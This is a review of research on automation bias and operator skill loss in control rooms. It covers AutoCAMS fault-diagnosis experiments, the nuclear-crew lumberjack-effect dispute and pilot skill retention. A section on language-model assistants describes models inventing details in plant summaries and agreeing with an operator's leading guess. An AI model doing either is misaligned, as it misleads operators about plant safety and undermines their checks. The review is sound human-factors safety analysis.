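Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people make commission errors because they fail to look at other information or because they discount it. Each scenario stated what the computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how reliable each was, so nobody had to search for anything. In a scenario about a damaged aircraft engine, 70 students mostly sided with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come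 mainly from failing to look at other information.

In the reactor scenarios, half of the 61 students saw the computer call for a shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and the other half saw the reverse. The average scores imply that students followed the computer in 68 percent of choices when it called for a shutdown, and the gauges in 69 percent when they did. Reliability still mattered, but so did a preference for acting, especially when inaction could release radioactivity. In the simulated flights, the wrong instructions always recommended an action, so some of the 65 percent may reflect this preference rather than special faith in automation.

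Reading about a gauge is very different from finding time to look at one during a fault, so to learn what busy people do, experimenters needed a record of every reading those people opened.

### Counting the readings people opened

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology obtained such a record with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which resembles a small process plant. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally run by themselves. Occasionally a valve leaks, sticks or blocks, or a sensor fails. The participant then has to identify the fault, send the right repair order and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. Participants also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, which keeps them busy.

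An automated aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. The participant can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of past values, but these stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for only ten seconds. The software logs each click.

To judge whether participants had checked enough, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, listed the readings needed to confirm each fault diagnosis and rule out the alternatives. The simplest faults needed two readings and others needed three or four. The most complex needed two readings and two control actions, because two different faults produced the same readings until someone intervened and watched the result. Each participant's score was the share of these steps completed before sending the repair order, so someone who opened three of four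 necessary readings scored 75 percent.

The AutoCAMS score measures how completely a person checked each diagnosis, which the verification rate does not. Someone who checked every diagnosis only a little could have a verification rate of 100 percent but a low AutoCAMS score, and might have skipped the only reading that contradicted the aid. The score meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of proper checking, at least for a system with nine possible faults.

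In the 2012 paper's first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen never had an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids for the middle three blocks. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the participant agreed. The experimenters warned these participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly but misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

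Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 participants without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially difficult to diagnose. The amount of help the aid gave made no significant difference (6, 7 and 5 people followed the wrong diagnosis in the three aided groups of 14).

Before that, the aided participants had checked conscientiously, completing an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary steps. They completed 97.6 percent for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complex, which took more work to check. Over time they also opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary. The researchers regard this as efficient, and it was efficient for confirming a diagnosis. But an operator who opens only the readings needed to test the assistant's account is less likely to notice a problem that the account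 leaves out.

On these figures, the aid was still worth having. Aided participants correctly identified nearly all the faults that the aid had diagnosed correctly, while the group without an aid identified about 91 percent. When the aid was wrong, 57 percent of aided participants still got the answer right. If *w* is the share of the aid's diagnoses that are wrong, aided accuracy is roughly

1 − 0.43*w*

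This falls to 0.91 when *w* is about 0.21, so an aid would have to be wrong on about one fault in five before people did better without it. The calculation assumes that people would check no more often if errors became more common, which is probably too pessimistic. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but the harm from one wrong diagnosis of a serious fault could outweigh the benefit of many quick, correct diagnoses of minor ones.

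### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. Skitka's explanation, that people don't look, applies only to the other seven.

The log shows that participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent their usual time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that those who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but were no longer paying attention to what they saw. The timing alone can't prove this, since the participants who caught the error may have looked longer because they had already noticed it.

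In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as participants accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and they were asked what they had just seen. Eleven of 88 participants accepted it. Six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

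Those three people would have seen a normal nitrogen flow if the aid had been right. Perhaps they never took in the number, or perhaps they did and the diagnosis then changed how they remembered it. Five people are too few to tell which is more common.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it. Counting opened displays would have missed about half the failures to verify. This is a more serious version of the problem Duley and colleagues found with superimposed displays, because these participants had chosen to open the readings to check the aid.

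### What changed the error rate

The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely between AutoCAMS experiments. It was 21 percent in an early study with 24 participants and 74 percent (17 of 23) in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. The 2010 review of complacency gives the second result as 18 of 24, apparently including a participant whom the researchers had excluded for ignoring instructions.

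| Experiment and group | Checking completed while the aid was right | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 60% | 17 of 23 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 93.5% | 18 of 42 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 92.0% | 9 of 44 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 97.4% | 2 of 44 |

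The checking figures for the second experiment come only from the participants who worked with the aid longest. The 60 percent figure may also rest on a broader list of readings than the others, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Still, poor checking probably explains much of the high error rate in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. People who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who later missed it. About four-fifths of those who missed it had not checked everything. But poor checking can't explain why the error rate in the third experiment's predecessor was twice that of people who had completed almost the same share of checks (92.0 percent against 93.5). Each person faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the estimates are rough, and none of these percentages is a reliable measure of how often operators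 follow bad advice.

Experiencing the aid's failures made a clearer difference. In the early study, some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system any more often between alarms, when the aid was reporting nothing.

Bahner and colleagues then tested missed alarms instead. During training, half of the participants used an aid that failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, while the others were only warned that failures might occur. In the test, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct alarms. Eighty percent of those who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms. But the training did not make people any less likely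 to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end.

People therefore learned that a particular function of the aid could fail, not that the aid as a whole was fallible. This is partly sensible, since an assistant may be good at detecting faults and poor at diagnosing them. But an operator who has caught several wrong diagnoses may be no better prepared when the assistant fails to report a fault. The warned group did learn quickly from a real miss. When the aid missed another fault a little later, only 22 percent of the group failed to notice, almost the same as in the trained group.

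The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested how long people stay careful after seeing the aid make a mistake. Half of the participants saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 15 correct diagnoses to recover most of the way, but they kept checking thoroughly even as it recovered. At the end, 2 of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. This is encouraging, but the session lasted about two hours at most, and an operator might go months without seeing the aid make an error.

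The same experiment gives little support to the idea that each correct diagnosis makes people more likely to follow a wrong one. Among people who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if complacency grew steadily, the second number should be higher than the first. Two hours may be too short for the effect to appear, or most of it may develop during training, when the aid was always right.

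Tiredness also had an unexpected effect. In another AutoCAMS experiment, 7 of 16 people tested during the day followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with only 1 of 16 tested at night after more than 20 hours awake. The tired participants checked more carefully, perhaps because they knew they were tired, and did worse on the side tasks. One night in a laboratory is weak evidence about a fourth consecutive night shift, but the result is a reason not to assume that complacency is worst when operators are exhausted.

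All these participants were students, and none was working in a real control room. The Berlin students had at least learned the system well enough to diagnose its faults themselves, which makes them a better stand-in for operators than people who had never seen it. They also knew they were in an experiment and that the aid could fail. Manzey and colleagues caution that effects that develop over months or years at work had only hours to develop in the laboratory.

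### What a written summary adds

The AutoCAMS aid displayed a short diagnosis from a fixed list of faults. A language model that summarises a plant in sentences can be wrong in more ways, and some of these errors make the checks in the experiments harder to do. The claims below about operators are inferences from those experiments, which did not test written summaries.

If a plant has 3,000 readings and the assistant writes a six-line summary at the start of a shift, it has to leave almost everything out. The operator can't tell whether the assistant examined an unmentioned tank and found it normal or never examined it. Suppose the summary covers a pump, a filter and a delayed delivery, but not the solvent tank, where the nitrogen flow has been rising for an hour. An operator who checks every line against the raw readings has a verification rate of 100 percent and still doesn't know about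 the leak. The students in Skitka's experiment had only four gauges and a map to watch, and they still missed 41 percent of the events that the aid did not announce.

Language models also sometimes invent details. A summary might read, "Tank pressure falling, second gauge agrees," when the second gauge has been out of service since Monday. This is worse than an ordinary wrong diagnosis, because the invented detail looks like the result of a check the operator would otherwise have made. Invented details also make it harder to count necessary readings. In AutoCAMS, the researchers could list in advance which readings a person needed to open for each of nine faults. Nobody can do this for every sentence a language model might write, so someone has to decide what counts as an adequate check after the sentence appears.

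Fluent wording may also discourage checking. An operator who sees a falling pressure and a zero nitrogen flow in an alarm list has to work out how they fit together. If the assistant writes a clear paragraph about a leaking vent, the operator gets a finished explanation, which may omit the zero flow or present it as a minor consequence of the leak. Three of the Berlin students remembered a normal nitrogen flow after reading only a one-line diagnosis. A full explanation, with causes in a sensible order, would give an operator even more specific expectations of the readings.

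The assistant may also word every statement with the same certainty, so "The vent valve is leaking" reads the same whether five sensors support it or it is a guess based on one. People in Skitka's scenarios used information about reliability sensibly when they had it, so operators would probably use it too if the assistant provided it. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is unlikely to replace this information, because it would appear beside good and bad statements alike. The word "Verify" appeared that way in the experiment with pairs and changed nothing. A stated probability would be more useful, provided that statements marked 90 percent are right about nine times in ten.

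Software can seem more reliable than it is even without a language model. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and preferred to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. The case involved neither AI nor a control room, and one researcher studying it blamed management more than technology. But the ledger didn't show whether a shortfall was a real loss or a software error, just as an AI assistant's summary doesn't show which of its sentences are wrong.

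An operator can also talk to a language model, which was impossible with the AutoCAMS aid. Suppose the operator suspects the vent valve and types, "Is the vent on the solvent tank leaking again?" Language models tend to agree with their users, so the reply may be that a leaking vent would explain the falling pressure. That is true, but a failed nitrogen supply would explain it too. The operator now seems to have two opinions in favour of the vent, although the second came from the first, much as the Royal Majesty's paper chart and radar map agreed because both used the same receiver. Asking "What could explain this fall in pressure, and which readings would tell the causes apart?" doesn't give the model a guess to agree with, and the answer sends the operator back to check the nitrogen flow.

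## Do trained crews in realistic control rooms show the same effects?

The people who followed wrong diagnoses in the Berlin experiments were students with a day's training. Licensed operators train for far longer, work in crews and have seen many odd readings. This experience might make them check more, or less if it has taught them that the equipment is usually right. Fewer experiments have tested trained crews, and researchers disagree sharply about what those experiments show.

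### The taller the tree

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. Software that diagnoses why a tank's pressure is falling has a higher degree than software that only plots the trend, and software that also opens the valve has a higher degree still. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. Each study measured performance on the automated task and either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure.

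With more automation, people did routine work better and with less effort, but they coped worse when the automation failed and knew less about the state of the system. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses seemed most likely once automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. If so, an assistant that recommends actions would be riskier than one that only summarises. In AutoCAMS, however, people followed a wrong diagnosis about as often whether or not the aid also proposed repairs.

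Almost none of this evidence came from working professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, because few existed when they collected their data in 2013.

### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews. Eight crews of three each worked with four degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the behaviour of the plant. The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helps a crew through the steps of a procedure and, in its more automated forms, does more of the work itself.

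Each scenario began with a routine half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve opened and then failed to close, the same kind of fault that began the loss of coolant at Three Mile Island. The procedure system could not move to its next step, and the crew was supposed to shut a second valve, the block valve, to stop the flow. Later, a disturbance such as a leak or a stopped cooling pump made the relief system operate again, and it operated once more after the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to deal with the faulty valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

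If the lumberjack effect applied, crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and handled the valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant difference in how crews handled the failure, and no difference in workload. Situation awareness rose as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning already had other reasons for doubt. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, they reanalysed several older simulator experiments. In one from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This is weak evidence about crews, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

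In another experiment in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers expected crews to lose track of the plant. They searched performance scores, videos and interviews, found 17 episodes in which this had probably happened, and asked plant experts to examine each one. They concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

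### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but argued that the valve experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down, recommends a wrong step or fails to report a problem. In the experiment, the procedure system kept working after the valve broke. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so finding no harm would not be surprising.

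They also doubted that the experiment had measured awareness of the plant's current state. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. General knowledge of the plant would raise the score. In the solvent tank example, an operator could score well by knowing that nitrogen flow matters when pressure falls, without knowing that the flow is now zero.

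With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. As a rough guide, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect.

The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so Jamieson and Skraaning had tested only one side of the lumberjack effect.

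The crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation increased, operators reported more difficulty working with it and more trouble staying involved. Both results were statistically significant, and the 2018 slides by Jamieson and Skraaning mark them as support for the model. Wickens and colleagues thought the 2020 article gave too little weight to these ratings, which in their view addressed the research question most directly.

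### The dispute continues

Endsley, who developed a widely used test of situation awareness, responded to these objections in 2024. She rejected the one about the valve, arguing that many real automation failures begin with a fault in the underlying equipment. She largely agreed with the other four and added some of her own. Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so crews could expect one after the first scenario. The awareness questions came at the end, when operators might already have worked out what had gone wrong. And people following a checklist with no competing task are less likely to lose track than people doing several jobs at once.

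Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews did have competing tasks, because problems in the simulated plant built up at the same time. They had also randomised the order of the conditions. If crews had learned in the first scenario to close the block valve, nearly all of them would have done so promptly in the later ones. But crews differed widely in whether they found this solution and when they used it.

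They answered the criticism of their sample with a reanalysis that added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated its statistical power as 0.94, meaning a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The reanalysis again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). On awareness, they answered that no measure of it has been sufficiently validated for process control and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. They thought the crews' poor ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation.

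Endsley also argued that a few studies without the effect cannot refute it, because the claim is only that more automation makes such problems more likely. Skraaning and Jamieson took the model to predict an effect of automation in general and wanted that prediction confirmed in realistic settings. Endsley is right that one crew coping well does not disprove the claim, but it is still testable, because a higher probability of failure should appear as a difference in averages if enough crews take part.

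Endsley also drew on 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classed 58 percent of them as involving pilots who had lost awareness or were no longer closely involved in the flight. Professional training therefore does not prevent the problem, but we can't tell from these cases whether more automation makes it more common, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation kept tired pilots out of trouble.

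The reanalysis largely answers the objection about sample size, at least for response time and performance. The awareness result is less secure. Operators may well have become better at knowing which measurements mattered, which is part of understanding a plant, but to act they also need to know the current values of those measurements.

The objection about what failed matters most for a control room assistant. When the relief valve stuck, the procedure system stopped, which alerted the crew that something was wrong. An assistant that writes a false summary gives no such warning. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that licensed crews with automated procedures can handle a fault in the plant as well as crews without them, but it does not test whether they would notice a mistake by the assistant. Researchers could test that by having the software report "relief valve closed" while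 the valve was open and recording which crews checked the pressure.

### Controllers and signallers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation. The controllers had to spot aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other, and an automated aid warned them of these conflicts. The aid improved their performance when it was reliable. When the researchers made it miss a conflict, controllers tended to do worse than when they worked without it. Eye tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

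The radar gave the controllers their raw readings, so this result closely matches the concern about control room assistants. It also suggests that the attention explanation from the student experiments applies to professionals. But a controller may look at the radar less partly because of how they generally work, rather than because of the aid.

The experiment was also too small to show whether the lumberjack effect occurred. With 20 controllers, the drop in performance had a p-value of 0.14, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven even if the aid had no effect. Endsley counted the result as support for the lumberjack effect, and noted that controllers had faced the unreliable aid last, when practice should have helped them. Jamieson and Skraaning listed it as no effect in their table of studies from complex settings.

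Railway signalling is a closer comparison to a control room. Balfe and colleagues (2015) simulated a signalling workstation with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the signaller controlled the movement of every train. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the highest, software set their routes from the timetable. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level.

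This result favours automation, and it held in both normal and disrupted traffic. However, Balfe and colleagues did not compare correct with incorrect advice. Software that handles a disrupted timetable well makes a signaller's shift easier, but the workload ratings can't show whether the signaller would notice the software sending a train the wrong way.

### An AI assistant in a simulated chemical plant

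Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant much like the one in the solvent tank example. Their simulated plant made formaldehyde from methanol stored in a tank under nitrogen. The 48 participants were mostly students, many of them in chemical engineering master's programs. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had an AI panel that named the probable fault and recommended what to do.

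The assistant combined a model of the plant's physics and probabilities with software trained by trial and error to find good control settings. It did not use a language model. The plant model gave a safe range, and the trained software chose an exact value. If that value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

In one scenario, the automatic nitrogen control failed and the tank pressure began to fall. The assistant recommended switching to manual control and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, so the participant had to switch to a backup and slow the pump while the backup started. The last scenario began with a cooling water fault that nobody could fix from the control room, so the participant had to call the supervisor and control the reactor's temperature in the meantime.

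| Measure | Participants with the AI panel, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and respond | Faster in the two nitrogen scenarios, no significant difference in the third |
| Live questions on monitoring and intervention | Lower scores |
| Live questions on planning | No significant difference |
| Self-rated situation awareness | No significant difference |
| Total workload | No significant difference |
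| Frustration | Lower |

The experimenters asked the live questions while participants were running the plant, and participants filled in the self-rating scale after each scenario. The two methods gave conflicting results. When things are going well, people may not notice that they know less about a plant. If so, a plant that relied on operators' self-ratings would miss the change. But the live questionnaire had only three questions, so it gives a rough picture of what participants knew.

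Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Their eye-tracking maps show that during critical alarms, participants with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the diagrams that show the state of the plant. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant made the task simpler. It may have, but reading the procedures and opening the diagrams are also the checks that disappeared in the tank example. Both groups had nearly the same outcomes, so the faster responses did not clearly make the plant safer.

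The paper's abstract reports increased situation awareness, but its results report lower scores for the AI group. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggested that participants had relied too much on the assistant. That explanation doesn't fit well with a finding by Abbas and colleagues that participants who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often, and kept closer to its recommended values, tended to score higher on the live questions. If following the advice blindly had lowered awareness, the participants who followed it most closely should have scored lowest. Perhaps the more attentive participants did everything better, including reading the suggestions.

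The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as "ideally optimal" and measured how far each participant strayed from them. The assistant's first suggestion failed in two of the three scenarios. When the main nitrogen supply failed, for example, the assistant first diagnosed a control valve fault, then reassessed after ten seconds and identified the right fault. Participants therefore saw the assistant revise its advice without ever having to correct it themselves. An operator who learned from this experience might reasonably wait for the next update instead of opening the nitrogen display.

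The study also compared the assistant with only one alternative. The comparison was part of a larger experiment with 92 participants, which varied both the alarms and the form of the procedures (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Participants with paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority rated their procedures most helpful, by a small margin. A plant might therefore get some of the benefits it hopes for from an assistant by improving its alarms and procedures, which would leave more of the diagnosis to the operator.

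### Can students stand in for operators?

Participants in the formaldehyde experiment rated their familiarity with control rooms at about 2 out of 5. Researchers use students because licensed operators are few and busy. The nuclear and air traffic experiments used professionals, and their samples were small as a result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Human Performance Test Facility partly to find out how far students can substitute for operators.

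The facility gives students a simpler version of the job that should be about as demanding for them as the full job is for an operator. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that the researchers reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43 percent. Participants follow a procedure in which they check a reading once, watch a reading for a change, or operate a control.

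Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*. The two groups rated mental demand, effort, frustration and overall workload similarly, and their heart and brain measurements did not differ significantly. Another 30 experts, who used an older simulator with physical controls, gave a clearly different spread of workload ratings from the first 18. They also worked through a longer emergency procedure, so the simulator may not explain the difference. The equipment and the task seem to have affected workload at least as much as expertise did.

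The match between students and operators is weaker than it looks. With only 18 operators in one group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The researchers also designed the students' task to produce a similar workload, so finding one shows that the design succeeded but doesn't establish that students and operators think alike. The abstract of *Novices as models of expert operators* appropriately claims only that students can help to identify "workload-related safety concerns".

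Checking an assistant takes different skills from the facility's tasks. In those tasks, the procedure specifies which reading to check, whereas an operator who doubts a summary has to decide which reading would expose the error. Watkins and colleagues describe novices and operators as similar on tasks based on skills and rules. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault depends on knowledge of the plant, where the two groups differ most.

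Practice can reduce some of the difference between students and operators. Sixteen nuclear engineering undergraduates in South Korea worked through four rounds of scenarios on a simplified reactor simulator called Rancor Microworld, and by the end their accuracy was similar to that of operators. This is a reason to train student participants for more than a few hours, but operators also have less chance to use their expertise on a simplified plant.

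The facility's data also give some reason to doubt self-rated workload. When the NRC reanalyzed them, it found that both students and operators rated their workload lower than the physiological measurements suggested. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment reported no difference in total workload, but they may simply not have noticed one.

Watkins and colleagues used the facility to compare two intermediate degrees of automation during simulated emergencies: software that acted only with the operator's consent, and software that acted unless the operator intervened. The second did not reliably reduce workload and sometimes increased it, especially the feeling of time pressure, although some responses were faster. This differs from the general pattern in the 2014 meta-analysis. Participants who expected automation to be perfect reported higher workload, and their performance varied more.

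Trained operators may not always do better than students, so student results may not set an upper limit on these effects. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites systematic reviews in which experts were generally less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune to it. But in the 1998 cockpit experiment, more experienced pilots missed more of the problems that the automation failed to report.

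Student experiments are most useful for comparing designs, such as an assistant that shows its supporting readings and one that doesn't, because a display that makes a contradictory reading hard to find will probably hinder both students and licensed operators. They are a poor basis for predicting what share of wrong summaries licensed operators will miss, so a plant that needs that number has to test its own crews.

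### Language models and trained professionals

Very few published trials have tested a language-model assistant with operators in a realistic control room. Most work so far tests only the software. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for a test rig that imitates a small reactor. Given 31 measurements at once, the assistant identified fully inserted control rods, not equipment failure, as the reason power was zero. It also recommended moving the rods in steps of 5 percent, pausing 30 seconds after each.

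The project's engineers concluded that the assistant can improve operators' decisions and reduce their mental effort. Its correct diagnosis is a good reason to try it with operators, but its effects on them are still only predicted. An operator might find the explanation helpful, accept it without reading the 31 measurements, or both. In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) also propose an assistant for operators' tasks in a reactor simulator. In July 2026, researchers at a nuclear safety conference were still developing a framework for evaluating language models in the industry.

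Medicine has more evidence on how AI advice affects trained professionals. Stein cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4's help raised accuracy on a chest pain case from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. These are large gains for professionals, and control room operators might see similar ones on difficult faults.

In another experiment that Stein reviews, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations barely helped, as biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. At these rates, the gains and losses would balance if the advice were wrong in about 20 to 28 percent of cases, which is close to the one in five estimated for AutoCAMS.

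A good assistant should be wrong far less often than that, so the average result favours using it. The result for explanations is more worrying, because a written explanation is the main thing a language model adds to the older diagnostic aids. Operators have an advantage over clinicians reading a written case because the plant responds to what they do. If they replace the vent valve on the assistant's advice and the tank pressure keeps falling, they can tell that the advice was wrong, provided they check the pressure again.

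## Do operators lose skill as well as attention?

The experiments on checking lasted hours or days, which is long enough for people to stop looking at readings but not to forget what the readings mean. A control room may run the same assistant for years. An operator who has stopped opening the nitrogen display can start again on the next shift, after a reminder or a fright, but one who no longer knows what a zero nitrogen flow implies can regain that skill only through practice.

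Loss of skill and loss of attention look the same from the outside, because in both cases the operator doesn't challenge a wrong summary. A test with the assistant switched off can tell them apart, provided the trainer gives the operator a reason to look by saying that something is wrong. Attention can return quickly, as it did for the Berlin students who mostly overlooked the aid's first missed alarm but caught a later one.

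### Which skills does an assistant replace?

*A guide to enhancing process safety and plant efficiency*, by Leach, Wright and King, lists the key competencies of control room operators, including understanding the plant's state, gathering and interpreting data, detecting faults and handling upsets. Dividing operators' skill into scanning, diagnosis, manual control and a mental model of the process makes it easier to see which parts an assistant replaces.

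| Skill | In the tank example | What a summarising assistant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning: choosing readings and taking them in | Noticing 14 millibars where 20 is normal | Most of it, for faults the assistant reports |
| Diagnosis: working out the cause | Ruling out a faulty gauge, a running pump and a cold night | Nearly all of it, if the operator accepts the stated cause |
| Manual control: adjusting the process by hand | Setting the nitrogen flow without overshooting | None, unless the assistant also acts or supplies exact settings |
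| Mental model: knowing how parts of the plant affect each other | Knowing that high nitrogen flow with falling pressure means escaping gas | None directly, but the operator uses and corrects the model less often |

An operator's mental model is lasting knowledge of how the plant behaves, whereas situation awareness is knowledge of the plant's current condition. Operators need the model to choose which readings to check and to interpret them, so a poor model also weakens scanning and diagnosis. Automatic controllers already do much of the manual control, so an AI assistant mainly takes over diagnosis from operators.

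### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. It describes process plants and flight decks where a computer handles routine control and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The person therefore gets the cases that the designers could not automate, often with a fault already developing. Bainbridge concluded that this operator needs to be "more rather than less skilled" than average.

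Operators who only monitor a process get no practice controlling it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner's corrections make it swing above and below the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge also doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since operators develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked.

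Even a well-practised operator needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. A correct summary from an AI assistant might replace some of this preparation.

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills, so a plant might look safe for years before anyone noticed the loss.

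Bainbridge also discussed computers that only give advice. She argued that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She wondered whether operators would learn less about the process from a display that makes information effortless to absorb, because people remember better what they have had to think about. A fluent written summary is an extreme case of such a display.

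Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning, supported at some points by earlier experiments, and does not measure how much skill operators lose. Its points about manual control matter little for an assistant that only summarises, because the operator still uses the same controls, but its points about knowledge apply more directly. Bainbridge made an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Operators at the most reliable plants get less of this practice, so those plants may need to spend the most on training.

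### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend their careers supervising automation, so they are a good test of whether experienced operators lose skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a computer that plans and follows the route.

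The pilots' manual skills had held up well. On arrival at the airport, with no autopilot and no display showing them which way to steer, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times in 48. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the route computer. They remembered how to work the equipment: 15 of the 16 could tune a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning an unsuccessful approach by two nautical miles or more, three went below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no significant error.

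Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced instrument faults. When the altimeter in front of them gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, and 11 compared it with another altimeter. Twelve still followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. These were all five who had made no comparison and seven of the 11 who had. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

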